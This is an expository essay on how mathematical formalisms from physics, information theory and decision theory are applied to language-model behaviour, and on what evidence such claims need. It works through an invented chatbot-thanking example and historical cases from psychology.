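# When mathematical formalism outruns the evidence in theories of machine cognition

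## Formal theories of machine cognition and the data behind them

Formal theories of machine cognition are mathematical accounts of how AI systems behave and what goes on inside them. Most recent ones concern large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Researchers usually borrow a formalism, meaning a set of mathematical terms and rules, rather than invent a new one. Most of these formalisms come from geometry, statistical physics, information theory or decision theory, where they already have a track record. Researchers then describe a conversation that keeps drifting to the same subject as having an "attractor", and a model that chooses consistently as having a "utility function".

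Some of this borrowing has produced predictions that held up. Some of it restates in symbols what any reader of the transcripts could already see. In 2015 the economist Paul Romer popularized the term "mathiness" for mathematics that impresses or obscures instead of clarifying. Equations that predict and equations that only restate can look much the same, so a reader has to look at the data behind them.

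### Where the data come from

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Baptista, Stuart and Tran (2026), in *Large Language Models*, set out the procedure for mathematicians. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token in a vocabulary of tens of thousands. A program draws one token according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, and the model runs again on the longer text. The probabilities come from scores called logits. If token $i$ has the logit $z_i$, its probability is

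$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where $T$, the "temperature", is a number that the operator sets. Take two candidate tokens with logits 2 and 1. At $T=1$ the higher-scoring token comes up 73% of the time, at $T=0.5$ it comes up 88% of the time, and as $T$ approaches zero it comes up always. The random draw is why the same prompt gives different answers, and an early difference tends to grow, because every later token depends on the ones before it.

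Outputs often still vary when the temperature is set to zero, though in principle they shouldn't. The AI company Thinking Machines, in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), ran one prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All of them were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 runs gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The answers differed because the number of requests a server handles at once changes the order in which it adds numbers, which changes the rounding. The variation is far larger at more usual settings. In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), almost every repeated run at temperature 0.7 produced a new answer.

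Outsiders usually have only behavioural data, meaning the model's outputs. Companies run their most powerful models on their own machines, and users send in text and get text back, as *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (2025) describes. Evaluators call this black-box access, and according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) it is typical of most current third-party evaluations. When developers publish a model's weights, anyone can have white-box access, which includes the weights and the network's internal activity. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) points out that limits on the number of queries can leave black-box evaluators with too few runs for sound statistics, and that no amount of sampling efficiently covers the space of possible prompts.

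### The borrowed vocabularies

Researchers use geometric terms because training assigns every token to a point in a space of many dimensions. They place whole replies in such a space too and use distance to measure difference in meaning, so "many thanks" should lie close to "I'm so grateful" and far from a paragraph on tax law. A manifold is a smooth surface with fewer dimensions than the space around it, as the Earth's surface has two dimensions in a space of three. The claim that a model's replies lie on a manifold means that a few numbers are enough to locate any one of them. *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (Kaplanski, 2026) defines an attractor, for models fed their own output, as a pattern that the loop tends to settle into and return to after small disturbances. The attractor's basin is the set of states that settle into it, as rain falling anywhere in one valley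 runs to the same lake.

The physical vocabulary has an exact mathematical basis. The formula for token probabilities is also the Boltzmann distribution, which physicists use to calculate how often a system at a given temperature occupies a state of a given energy. The logit with its sign reversed takes the place of energy. *Words as Difference Makers* (2026) explains that the sampling parameter "temperature" got its name from this shared form. The likeness is only formal; *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (2026) observes that no variable in the computation represents the physical temperature of the hardware, or whether the chosen token is correct. "Phase transition" is another of these physical terms. Water changes abruptly when its temperature crosses the freezing point by a fraction of a degree, and some researchers have looked for a comparably sharp change in generated text, from repetitive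 to incoherent, as the sampling temperature rises.

Information theory measures how uncertain a draw is by its entropy, $H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$, in bits. If two tokens are equally likely, the entropy is one bit. If one of them has a probability of 99%, the entropy falls to about 0.08 bits. Compression means writing the same content with fewer symbols. Baptista and colleagues illustrate it with the string *abcababc*. They replace the most common pair, *ab*, with *d*, which gives *dcddc*, and then replace *dc* with *e*, which gives *ede*. This reduces eight symbols to three but requires remembering two definitions. Developers build token vocabularies in the same way.

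A utility function, a concept from decision theory, gives each outcome a single number, such that the chooser picks outcomes with higher numbers more often. The numbers 3, 2 and 1 fit a model that prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water. If the same model also reliably prefers water to tea, no three numbers fit its choices. The claim that a model has a utility function has content because choices like these would refute it. A theorist can always avoid this refutation by letting the value of tea depend on what else is on offer. But *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (2020) points out that utility maximisation with no limit on that dependence can explain any data, and so is vacuous.

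### Three strengths of claim

In an invented example, a chatbot holds 100 long conversations with a copy of itself, and in 80 of them the two end up thanking each other, message after message. An observer writes that the chatbot "falls into an attractor". The observer could mean an analogy, a fitted description or a statement about mechanism, and each needs different evidence. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) reports measurements of real conversations.

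Used as an analogy, the phrase needs almost no evidence beyond the 80 conversations. They tend to end up in one place, as a marble in a bowl does. The philosopher Mary Hesse, whose scheme is summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science*, sorted the features of an analogy into those that both things share, those that they don't share, and those where nobody yet knows. The chatbot and the marble both have a usual end point, but the marble can return to exactly the place it left, whereas a conversation only gets longer. Nobody knows whether the conversation would come back after a push, and the analogy is useful because it suggests an experiment to find out. Authors sometimes acknowledge that they are only drawing an analogy. *Measuring the Machine* (2026), which describes clusters of meaning as "basins of attraction", presents its picture of them as a visual metaphor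 and not a scientific diagram.

*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (Li and Liu, 2026) uses an equation from the physics of free energy to describe how further training shifts a model's probabilities. In the idealised case, the equation implies that a behaviour that starts out 100 times rarer than its competitor overtakes it only if its reward is higher by more than 4.6 times a constant, which sets how closely the new model must stay to the old one. The paper also describes a looser landscape of basins, tails and barriers, which a reader can reject while accepting the equation. Li and Liu call the idea behind this landscape a diagnostic concept, with no unique way to estimate it.

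A fitted description commits the observer to numbers. Let $x_t$ be the share of sentences in message $t$ that express thanks, and suppose that

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + k\,(a - x_t) + \text{noise}.$$

Here $a$ is the level at which the thanking settles, and $k$ is the fraction of the remaining gap that each message closes. Both are free parameters, which the observer fits to the data. Extra free parameters usually improve the fit even when the theory is wrong. *Topological Representational Similarity Analysis in Brains and Beyond* (2024) makes this point about models of brain data.

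The equation also rests on a linking assumption, a claim that a mathematical term stands for something measurable. Here, the assumption is that a count of thankful sentences captures the state of the conversation. It may not, because two chatbots that politely thank each other while working through a proof would score much like two that have nothing left to say. Tal (2013), in *Old and New Problems in Philosophy of Measurement*, describes how long it took to settle such a link for temperature. Thermometers disagreed because different fluids expand at different rates when heated, and scientists of the mid-nineteenth century settled on air only after detailed experiments on which fluid gave the most reproducible readings. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, notes that the state of a text generator is everything written so far, which grows with each token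 and never recurs. Any attractor must therefore be an attractor in some chosen summary of the text, such as the most recent tokens.

Suppose the equation fits very well, with $a = 0.8$ and $k = 0.25$. If the thanking starts from zero, the average curve is $0.8\,(1 - 0.75^t)$, which rises quickly and levels off. A rival theory, in which nothing pulls the conversation anywhere, can produce the same curve. In that theory, the chatbot has learned from human transcripts that people thank each other more as a conversation goes on, so the amount of thanks depends only on the message number. The average curve of undisturbed conversations therefore cannot distinguish the two theories, however many conversations are collected.

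A disturbance would distinguish the two theories. If the experimenter inserts a blunt question about tax law at message 40 and the score drops to 0.2, the attractor equation predicts a score of 0.35 one message later and 0.61 after four. If thanks depend only on the message number, the score should return to 0.8 at once. A score that stayed low permanently would count against both theories. For the test to count, the experimenter must fix $a$ and $k$ beforehand, using only the undisturbed conversations, so that 0.61 is a held-out prediction, meaning one about data not used to fit the theory.

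The observer also needs a null model, a comparison system that lacks the claimed structure, to see what result the method gives without it. The observer could build one by splicing together fake conversations, taking message 1 from one transcript, message 2 from another, and so on. No message in a fake conversation responds to the one before it, so there can be no pull. But splicing leaves the averages unchanged, so fitting the average curve will still yield $k = 0.25$, which means that this value is not evidence of a pull.

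Farid measured how closely the internal states of different tokens align, on a scale from 0 to 1, across the twelve layers of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Alignment stayed between 0.76 and 0.87 in the trained model, but it also climbed from 0.19 to 0.80 in an untrained copy with random weights, so high alignment late in the network is not a sign of learning. *Power-Law Correlations Without Apparent Temperature-Tuned Criticality in Fixed-Tree Hierarchical Languages* (2026) gives reason for similar caution. It reports slowly fading correlations between distant parts of a text in a simple artificial language with no apparent phase transition, although such correlations are among the signs researchers have offered for one.

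A claim about mechanism goes further than any of this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) gives a definition it describes as widely adopted, on which a mechanism consists of parts whose activities and interactions are organised so as to be responsible for the phenomenon. The entry contrasts this with a model that only relates inputs to outputs. Saying that a powder causes hallucinations because it has a hallucinogenic virtue redescribes the effect without explaining it, and "the chats end in thanks because there is a thanks attractor" can do the same. To support a mechanistic reading of that sentence, a researcher would need access to the network's internals and would have to find a representation there, a pattern of activity that carries information about how thankful the exchange has become. Suppressing that pattern should stop the chats from moving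 towards thanks, and strengthening it early should make the thanks come sooner. The way the pattern carries over from message to message should also account for the measured $k$.

Black-box experiments can still find causes. Heating explains why a balloon expands, even if no one mentions molecules. Similarly, if the two copies' mutual thanks disappear when one copy is told never to express gratitude, then that copy's thanks were part of the cause.

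The same term can have strong support in one part of a paper and weak support in another. Few authors label their terms as carefully as Farid, who goes through fifteen concepts from dynamical systems theory and marks each use as proved for a mathematical model, measured in trained networks, or conjectured. The measured uses include repetition loops, in which a model writes the same phrase over and over. The conjectures include the idea that prompts divide into basins, some leading into loops and some not.

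### What makes data thin

Data are thin when too many different theories would fit them equally well, so the same data can be adequate for one claim and thin for another. The 100 invented conversations are decent evidence that this chatbot's long chats usually end in thanks. They are very thin evidence for an attractor, because none of them includes a disturbance.

Small samples are the most obvious reason the evidence falls short of the formalism. If only 60% of conversations ended in thanks, all five in a sample of five would still do so about 8% of the time. The range of prompts matters as much as the number of runs, because models are sensitive to small changes in wording, and a hundred runs of one opening line reveal little about other openings. A result from one model or task also doesn't automatically apply to others. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives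 the example of a mathematics exam that bans calculators and so uses numbers chosen for easy arithmetic. A model's score on those problems would not predict how it handles larger numbers. The paper reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and about 12% drew their questions solely from readily available datasets. These published benchmarks had far more items than the handful of transcripts behind many theories of machine behaviour.

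Missing repeats and controls do the most damage to claims about attractors. Kaplanski ran the same prompt twice without interference, let the model continue its own text for 30 steps each time, and sorted the end states into clusters. In the main setting, the two runs ended in different clusters about 35% of the time, which a single run per prompt could not have shown. An experimenter who inserted a sentence and saw half the runs end in a different cluster might report a powerful effect, even though most of those changes would have happened without it.

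The chatbot's long conversations usually end in mutual thanks. The attractor equation adds to this plain description that a disturbed conversation will return to mutual thanks, and how fast. For any formal theory of a model's behaviour, we can ask what the mathematics adds to the plain description and whether anyone has checked that part.

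## What formalism adds and what a good fit can show

### The case for formalising early

Writing a theory as equations can improve it before anyone collects data. Guest and Martin (2021), in *How Computational Modeling Can Force Theory Building in Psychological Science*, argue that building a computational model obliges psychologists to specify intuitions that would otherwise go unexamined. The two chatbots that end up thanking each other show how this works. A natural explanation in words is that each copy returns the thanks it receives. If $x_t$ is again the share of sentences in message $t$ that express thanks, the explanation becomes

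$$x_{t+1} = c\,x_t$$

where $c$ is the fraction of the thanks that a reply returns. This equation fails at once. With $c = 0.9$, a conversation that starts at 0.5 fades to 0.06 within 20 messages. With $c = 1.1$ it passes 1 after eight messages, which no share can do, and if $c$ is exactly 1 the thanking stays wherever it began. The verbal version took for granted that the copies also offer some thanks unprompted. If $b$ stands for that amount, then

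$$x_{t+1} = b + c\,x_t$$

which settles at $b/(1-c)$. With $b = 0.2$ and $c = 0.75$ it settles at 0.8. This is the attractor equation again, with $k = 1 - c$.

The repaired equation makes a prediction nobody had in mind. If the experimenter forbids one copy to express thanks, the other copy has nothing to return, and its own thanks should drop from 0.8 to 0.2. In the rival theory, the amount of thanks depends only on the message number, so the unrestricted copy should stay at 0.8. In words, both theories amount to "the chats end in thanks", and their supporters could agree for years. The equations give very different values, and anyone with black-box access can test which is closer.

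Formalising can also show that a theory is implausible as it stands. In *Theory Before the Test*, van Rooij and Baggio (2021) imagine an animal that visits several feeding sites and returns home, choosing an order in which the food is worth the travel. Formally, the animal must find a round trip on which the total effort of travel is no more than the total value of the food. This is equivalent to the travelling-salesperson problem, and the time needed to solve it grows exponentially with the number of sites. Five sites allow 120 orders, and 20 sites allow more than two quintillion. No animal has a general ability to solve this problem. The theory remains plausible if the animal visits only a few sites, or if every site holds plenty of food, and we can use either restriction to predict where foraging should start to go wrong.

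Van Rooij and Baggio acknowledge that a formal version of a theory can fail because of a choice its author made for convenience. They could equally have had the animal collect the most food for a given amount of travel, or travel least for a given amount of food, and the verbal theory is compatible with either. They therefore treat intractability as a sign that a theory needs more constraints, not as proof that the idea behind it is wrong.

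In AI safety, one argument for formalising early is that researchers worry about systems more capable than any that exist, and waiting for data on them could be dangerous. Defenders of mathematical work add that theorists described several problems years before machine-learning researchers began to study them in working systems. They also point out that proofs require fewer resources than experiments on large models.

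The purest example is agent foundations, a branch of AI safety that tries to work out mathematically what an agent is. Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations*, describes it as not quite mathematics and not quite science. Mathematicians don't require their axioms to match anything real, whereas Altair wants to understand a real phenomenon. But Altair runs no experiments, and works by reading mathematics and trying to prove theorems. In Altair's view, powerful agents don't exist yet, current AI models don't display the phenomenon, and researchers lack understanding more than data. Altair's precedent is the theory of computation, which Alan Turing set out in 1936, apparently without needing experiments to solve any difficulty.

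One commenter on Altair's post disputed the precedent, arguing that people remember the abstract mathematics that turned out to be useful and forget the much larger amount that didn't, and that computation may have been unusually easy to formalise. The commenter added that humans and current AI models are both somewhat agent-like and available for study, and asked why we should trust a theory of agents about future systems if it yields no insight into either. Another commenter replied that thought experiments had produced some of the most valuable ideas in physics, and that most experiments don't produce anything valuable either. Altair answered that there was nothing to check yet because no theory included strong claims, but that the whole point was to apply one eventually.

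The precedent is weaker than it looks, because engineers built computers to fit Turing's definition, whereas developers do not design a language model to fit a definition of an agent. They train it and then find out how it behaves. A proof can establish what follows from the definition, but only observations of a given model can support the linking assumption that the model meets it.

### What a good fit leaves out

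The usual evidence for a formal theory is a graph in which the theory's curve passes close to the data points. Roberts and Pashler (2000), in *How persuasive is a good fit?*, argued that such a graph shows very little by itself. Readers also need to know which results the theory could not have fitted, how firmly the data rule those results out, and whether any other result was likely. They could find no theory supported mainly by good fits that had led to demonstrable progress. Roberts later wrote, in Science 2.0's *Thorstein Veblen and Experimental Psychology*, that experimental psychologists had supported theories this way for more than 50 years and were still doing so.

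With $k$ between 0 and 1, the attractor equation's average curve can't overshoot the final level and come back, and it can't dip before it rises. A smooth rise is therefore a small success for the theory. But if real conversations do dip, and the observer responds by letting the final level $a$ change from message to message, the new theory fits the dip but would also have fitted almost any other pattern. Wilson and Collins (2019), in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, describe the extreme case, a model with one parameter for each choice that a person made. It fits those choices perfectly but can't predict the next one.

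Whether a theory's prohibition can be tested in practice depends on how much the data vary. Four messages after the question about tax law, the attractor equation predicts a score of 0.61 and the message-number theory predicts 0.80. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 0.3 across conversations. The average of ten disturbed conversations then has a margin of error of about 0.19, so a result of 0.70 is compatible with both theories. With 100 conversations, the margin shrinks to about 0.06, and the same result would count against both.

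It also matters what else could plausibly have happened. If the observer predicts only that the score will be "recovering" after four messages, almost every theory of chatbots predicts the same, because few people expect a model to keep discussing tax law indefinitely after a single question. The observer therefore learns nothing from being right. Correctly predicting 0.61 would be more informative, because few other theories would give a value near that.

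Statisticians have ways to charge a theory for its flexibility. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) both start from $\ln L$, the logarithm of the probability that the fitted theory gives to the data. For $m$ free parameters and $N$ observations,

$$\text{AIC} = 2m - 2\ln L, \qquad \text{BIC} = m \ln N - 2\ln L$$

and lower scores are better. Suppose a chatbot chooses between two equally good answers 100 times, and picks the one listed first 60 times. An observer proposes that it favours the first position, with one free parameter for the strength of the bias. The null model is a fair coin, which has none. Wilson and Collins recommend fitting random responding as a model in its own right, since people who aren't paying attention often behave that way. Here, fitting the bias lowers $-2\ln L$ by 4.0. AIC charges 2 for the extra parameter and so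 prefers the bias, while BIC charges $\ln 100$, or 4.6, and prefers the coin. When the two criteria disagree like this, the sensible response is to collect more data.

Counting parameters can also miss flexibility. The curve $y = \sin(\theta x)$ has a single free parameter, but for almost any handful of measurement times, a large enough $\theta$ will bring it as close as you like to any values between −1 and 1. AIC and BIC apply the same complexity penalty to this curve as to the straight line $y = \theta x$, which also has one parameter but cannot fit arbitrary values in this way.

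The sine curve would fail on held-out data at the next measurement. Choosing held-out data from conversations takes some care, because the messages in a conversation depend on one another. A theory fitted to the odd-numbered messages could predict the even-numbered ones simply because neighbouring messages are alike. The observer should hold out whole conversations, preferably of a kind not used in the fit.

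### Whether the data can single out the theory

An equation can fit well even when the data can't determine some of its parameters. In the equation with returned and unprompted thanks, $b = 0.2$ and $c = 0.75$ give a final level of 0.8, but so do $b = 0.4$ and $c = 0.5$. The two parameters are therefore not identifiable from the ends of conversations alone, and an observer who looks only there can't tell a chatbot that returns most of the thanks it gets from one that offers more of its own. If the equation is right, the early messages will distinguish the two, because the thanking levels off faster when $c$ is smaller.

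Different logits can produce exactly the same token probabilities. Two tokens with logits of 2 and 1 at temperature 1 come up just as often as two with logits of 4 and 2 at temperature 2. Adding the same number to every logit also leaves the probabilities unchanged. Someone who sees only the outputs and doesn't know the temperature can therefore, at best, recover the differences between logits up to a common scale factor.

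Whole mechanisms can be unidentifiable in the same way. Van Rooij and Baggio describe two systems that multiply numbers, one by the method taught in schools and the other by repeated addition. Both give the same answers, so a researcher can't distinguish them by their answers alone. But a researcher can distinguish them by timing, because repeated addition takes twice as long to multiply a number by 24 as by 12. Identifiability therefore depends as much on what the researcher measures as on the theory.

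Researchers can check for the problem with parameter recovery. They simulate data from the theory with known parameter values, fit the theory to the simulated data, and see whether the fit recovers those values. Wilson and Collins did this for a standard model of learning. Simulated players made 1,000 choices between two slot machines that paid out 20% and 80% of the time. One parameter set how quickly a player learned from each payout, and another set how consistently the player chose the machine that seemed better. Over 1,000 repetitions, the fits recovered both parameters fairly well, but they recovered the consistency parameter reliably only between about 1 and 10. Above that range, players nearly always choose the machine that seems better, so very different values produce nearly the same choices. The fits also recovered the learning rate less well when the consistency parameter was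 outside that range.

Researchers choose which values to simulate, and the range that works best may not be the range that matters. *Estimating the Reliability and Stability of Cognitive Processes* is a study of the Implicit Association Test, in which people sort words or pictures at speed. It avoids this problem by taking its starting values from real participants' responses, so the simulation covers the values that people actually have.

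Wilson and Collins warn that parameter recovery is a best case, because the researcher fits the same theory that generated the simulated data. In the chatbot example, an observer could recover $k = 0.25$ perfectly from simulated attractors, but the spliced conversations give the same value even though they contain no pull toward an attractor. A useful recovery study also includes data simulated from rival theories.

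### Counting the checks in a potential

For some theories it's possible to count exactly how much the data could have contradicted. Potentials are a good example. Suppose a language model rewrites a text again and again, and each version falls into one of five states, such as five topics. Let $P(A \to B)$ be the probability that a text in state $A$ moves to state $B$ at the next step. In the form that physicists use for systems in equilibrium, a potential $V$ has to satisfy

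$$\ln \frac{P(A \to B)}{P(B \to A)} = V(A) - V(B)$$

for every pair of states that has steps in both directions. A step downhill is more likely than its reverse, by a factor that depends only on the size of the drop. A potential of this kind exists exactly when the system has detailed balance.

Five states make ten pairs, so there are ten log-ratios to explain. The potential has five values, but only differences between them matter, and the observer can set one of them to zero. That leaves four free parameters for ten numbers, and so six independent checks. In general, if $n$ states are joined into one network by $E$ two-way links, the number of checks is

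$$E - (n - 1)$$

which is also the number of independent loops in the network.

| Network | States | Two-way links | Free parameters | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 5 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Ring | 5 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Every pair linked | 5 | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| Large and sparse | 100 | 120 | 99 | 21 |

Fitting a chain of states tests nothing, because the fit is perfect whatever the model does. The observer sets the first state's value to zero, reads the second off the first log-ratio, the third off the next, and so on to the end. The same is true of any network without loops, even one with many states and an impressive-looking landscape.

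Differences in potential cancel around a loop, just as the climbs and descents on a walk cancel when you return to where you started, so the log-ratios around any loop must add up to zero. Song, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Detailed Balance in Large-Language-Model-Driven Agents*, applied this rule to 140 triplets of words that a language model had generated. Triplets can overlap, so their number overstates the evidence. For example, five fully linked states contain ten triangles, but if six suitably chosen triangles satisfy the rule, the other four must satisfy it too.

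Here is a loop that fails. A text in state $A$ moves to $B$ with probability 0.6, and a text in $B$ moves back to $A$ with probability 0.2. The same holds from $B$ to $C$ and from $C$ to $A$. Each log-ratio is $\ln 3$, about 1.1, so the sum around the loop is

$$3 \ln 3 \approx 3.3$$

where a potential needs 0. The first two links alone fit a potential perfectly, with $B$ lower than $A$ by 1.1 and $C$ lower than $A$ by 2.2. They imply that a step from $A$ to $C$ should be nine times as likely as its reverse. In fact it is only a third as likely. The text goes round in circles, and no assignment of heights to the three states can describe that.

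An observer who records only how often each state occurs would miss this. By symmetry, the text spends a third of its time in each state, even though an average of three steps in every 15 go from $A$ to $B$ and only one goes back. Some authors define a potential as minus the logarithm of how often a state occurs. Such a potential exists for any system with stable frequencies, so it tests nothing. It only restates those frequencies in terms of energy, and here it would be flat.

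Sampling error limits even the good version of the test. With 100 observed steps out of each state, the sum in the failing loop has a standard error of about 0.45, so 3.3 is clearly different from zero. If the forward and reverse probabilities were 0.45 and 0.35, the sum would be 0.75 with a standard error of 0.39, and a conventional significance test would miss the circulation about half the time. A result consistent with detailed balance can therefore mean either that the system has detailed balance or that the sample was too small to detect a violation.

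Summary statistics such as correlations need a null model. Suppose the log-ratios are independent random numbers centred on zero, and an observer fits a potential to them by least squares. On average, the fit accounts for a share $(n-1)/E$ of their variation. That share is 40% for five fully linked states and 82.5% for the large sparse network in the table, where it corresponds to a correlation of about 0.91 between the fitted and measured log-ratios. Random numbers routinely produce a correlation that high in that network, though most readers would take it as strong support. The observer should either compare the correlation with this baseline or fit the potential on some links and predict the rest.

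### One structure under two names

Decision theorists fit the same structure to choices and call it utility. The Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians use to rank chess players as well as drinks, gives each option $i$ a positive weight $w_i$. The probability that $i$ wins a comparison with $j$ is

$$p_{ij} = \frac{w_i}{w_i + w_j}, \qquad \text{so that} \qquad \ln \frac{p_{ij}}{p_{ji}} = u_i - u_j$$

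where $u_i = \ln w_i$ is the utility of $i$. The log-ratio is again a difference between two numbers, one for each option. The loop rule and the count of checks follow as before.

Suppose a model chooses tea over coffee 75% of the time and coffee over water 75% of the time, so the odds are three to one in both cases. A Bradley-Terry utility then implies odds of nine to one for tea over water, or 90%. If the model instead chooses water over tea 75% of the time, the log odds around the loop sum to $3 \ln 3$, as in the failing loop of texts. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, point out that the condition on triplets is known as the product rule in psychology and as Kolmogorov's criterion for a reversible process in probability theory, and that it can also be read as conservation of energy.

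The equivalence is easy to see if we turn the choices into a process. A drinker holds one drink, gets a random offer of one of the other two, and swaps with the probability that the new drink wins the comparison. With weights of 9, 3 and 1, which reproduce the 75%, 75% and 90%, the drinker ends up holding tea 69% of the time, coffee 23% and water 8%. Swaps from tea to coffee are exactly as frequent as swaps from coffee to tea, and the same is true of the other pairs. *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* (2024) proves that the process has this property, called detailed balance, for any set of weights. Its potential is the utility with the sign reversed. When every pair is linked, detailed balance also implies that such weights exist. Georgakopoulos and Tyros (2016), in *The Bradley-Terry condition is L1-testable*, could therefore use a single algorithm to test whether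 comparisons fit a Bradley-Terry model and whether the matching process is reversible.

A physicist and an economist can fit the same formula to the same table of choices equally well. The physicist will report an energy landscape and the economist a set of preferences, and the fit can't show which description is right. Hamilton and colleagues collect more than 20 derivations of the formula, from psychological theories of choice to sudden-death play-offs and the playground game of conkers. A good fit doesn't show which of these processes, if any, produced the data.

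A failed loop can refute the formula without refuting the idea of a utility. The older Thurstone-Mosteller model also gives each option a single number, but it models each choice as a comparison of two noisy impressions with bell-shaped errors. From the same two rates of 75%, it predicts that tea beats water 91% of the time instead of 90%. Its loop sum is off by about 0.13, even though one number per drink generates every choice. Hamilton and colleagues note that the two models usually fit about equally well in practice. In this example, it would take thousands of choices between tea and water to tell them apart. A sum of 3.3, however, reflects preferences that run in a circle, which neither model allows.

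The two vocabularies lead to different predictions beyond the original comparisons. An energy should keep its value when the temperature changes, so halving the temperature should double every log-ratio. A utility should carry over to other kinds of choice. If all three drinks are offered together, the weights fitted to pairs predict that the model will pick tea 69% of the time. A transfer test would go further by checking whether the model still favours tea when nobody asks it to compare drinks, for instance when it orders refreshments for a meeting.

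## Information theory, catastrophe theory and the positivity ratio in psychology

Psychologists ran a transfer test of this kind in the 1950s. They had measured how much information people transmit when they name a tone or judge how salty a drink is, and they checked whether the same quantity would predict how many digits or words people can hold in memory. It didn't, and they learned something about memory from the result. Two later borrowings, catastrophe theory in the 1970s and the "positivity ratio" in 2005, became famous with much less testing.

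These episodes are well documented because people argued about them in print for years. They are useful for tracing how a formal theory goes wrong, for instance which linking assumption nobody checked and how long it took someone to notice. They are not a basis for estimating how often formal theories go wrong, because few historians study models that work for decades without dispute or bad models that everybody ignores.

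### Bits, reaction times and memory

Claude Shannon, a mathematician and engineer at Bell Labs, published information theory in 1948 as a theory of how much data a telephone or radio link can carry. It measures the information in a message by the probabilities of the possible messages, regardless of their meaning. *Information Processing* (Xiong and Proctor, 2018) reports a search for the term "information theory" in a database of psychology publications, which found no entries before 1950 and 153 from 1950 to 1956.

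One of the early successes concerned reaction times. In 1952 the British psychologist William Hick published experiments in which people responded to one of several lamps by pressing the matching key. The more lamps there were, the longer people took. In the form that psychologists usually quote, the average reaction time for $n$ equally likely lamps is

$$T = a + b\log_2 n$$

so going from two lamps to four costs as much extra time as going from four to eight. The logarithm isn't an arbitrary choice. As *Statistical Information and Uncertainty* explains, psychologists wanted a measure that adds up over independent events, and the probabilities of independent events multiply.

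Besides the obvious prediction that more options take longer, the mathematics gives a prediction for options that aren't equally likely, because entropy then replaces $\log_2 n$. Suppose one of four lamps lights up 85% of the time and the others 5% each. The entropy is 0.85 bits, less than the one bit for two equally likely lamps, so people should on average react faster with these four lamps than with those two. Ray Hyman tested predictions of this type in 1953 by making some lights more common than others and some sequences more likely than others. According to Xiong and Proctor, reaction times rose with the amount of information in both cases.

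Other experiments found differences that entropy can't account for. Paul Fitts and Charles Seeger combined three spatial layouts of eight lights with three layouts of responses, and people were faster and more accurate when the two layouts matched, even though eight equally likely lights carry three bits however they are arranged. Hick's data also couldn't separate uncertainty about which lamp would light from uncertainty about which key to press, because each lamp had its own key. Theories in which people accumulate evidence or search their memories also lead to much the same curve. Donald Laming, whose 1968 book took the information theory of reaction times furthest, later wrote that unpublished results had shown the idea to be hopeless.

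Miller (1956), in *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two*, treated a person as a communication channel. In an experiment by Irwin Pollack, listeners heard one tone at a time and identified it by number. They made no mistakes with two or three tones but many with 14. As Pollack added tones, the input information rose from 1 bit to 3.8 bits, but the information listeners transmitted levelled off at about 2.5 bits, equivalent to identifying six tones without error. Miller called this limit the channel capacity. It was surprisingly hard to change. Listeners who could identify five high tones in one series and five low tones in another couldn't identify all ten in a single series.

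In experiments on judgments such as loudness, saltiness and the size of squares, people's capacity averaged 2.6 bits, ranging from 1.6 for the curvature of a line to 3.9 for the position of a pointer. Miller found this range remarkably narrow, but it looks narrow partly because bits are a logarithmic measure. The highest figure is about two and a half times the lowest in bits, but five times the lowest when converted back into the number of things a person can tell apart, which runs from 3 to 15. Capacities also didn't add up as those of independent channels would. People managed 1.9 bits for saltiness alone, and Miller reckoned that saltiness and sweetness together might give 3.8, but the measured figure was 2.3.

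The memory experiment was a harder test. Most people can repeat about seven decimal digits, and each digit carries 3.3 bits, so memory might hold a fixed total of about 23 bits. A word drawn from a list of 1,000 carries about 10 bits. If the theory were right, people should remember 23 binary digits but only two or three such words. Hayes tested five kinds of material and found that people remembered about nine binary digits and about five words, so the total ranged from 9 bits to around 50. Pollack repeated the experiment more elaborately and got essentially the same result.

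Miller concluded that memory holds a fixed number of items, or "chunks", however many bits each contains. This suggested that people could remember more by packing more into each chunk. Sidney Smith, who could remember a string of 12 digits, each from 0 to 7, trained himself to translate every three binary digits into one of these. He then remembered 36 binary digits, as predicted, and about 40 when he used larger groups. Chunks described memory better than bits did, but Miller admitted that they were less clearly defined. Five remembered words are also about 15 speech sounds, and the definition gives no rule for which to count. Miller suspected it was a coincidence that the number seven turned up both in memory and in judgements of single tones.

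### Shannon's warning and Luce's explanation

By then information theory had become fashionable far beyond psychology. In December 1953 *Fortune* magazine introduced it to the general public by comparing it to relativity and quantum theory. Shannon had seen a draft and unsuccessfully asked for a more modest opening, according to *TMI*, a chapter from his biography. Two years later, the chairman of the radio engineers' group on information theory asked in its newsletter whether the group should extend its interests to management, biology, psychology and linguistics.

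Shannon responded in March 1956, the month Miller's paper appeared, with a short editorial called "The Bandwagon". He warned that information theory was not necessarily relevant to psychology or economics. Noll, in *Claude E. Shannon*, quotes the editorial's judgement that the subject had been "sold, if not oversold". Shannon expected many of the theory's concepts to prove useful in other fields and thought some of the results there promising. But he insisted that translating the words into a new field wasn't enough, and that researchers would have to go through "the slow tedious process of hypothesis and experimental verification".

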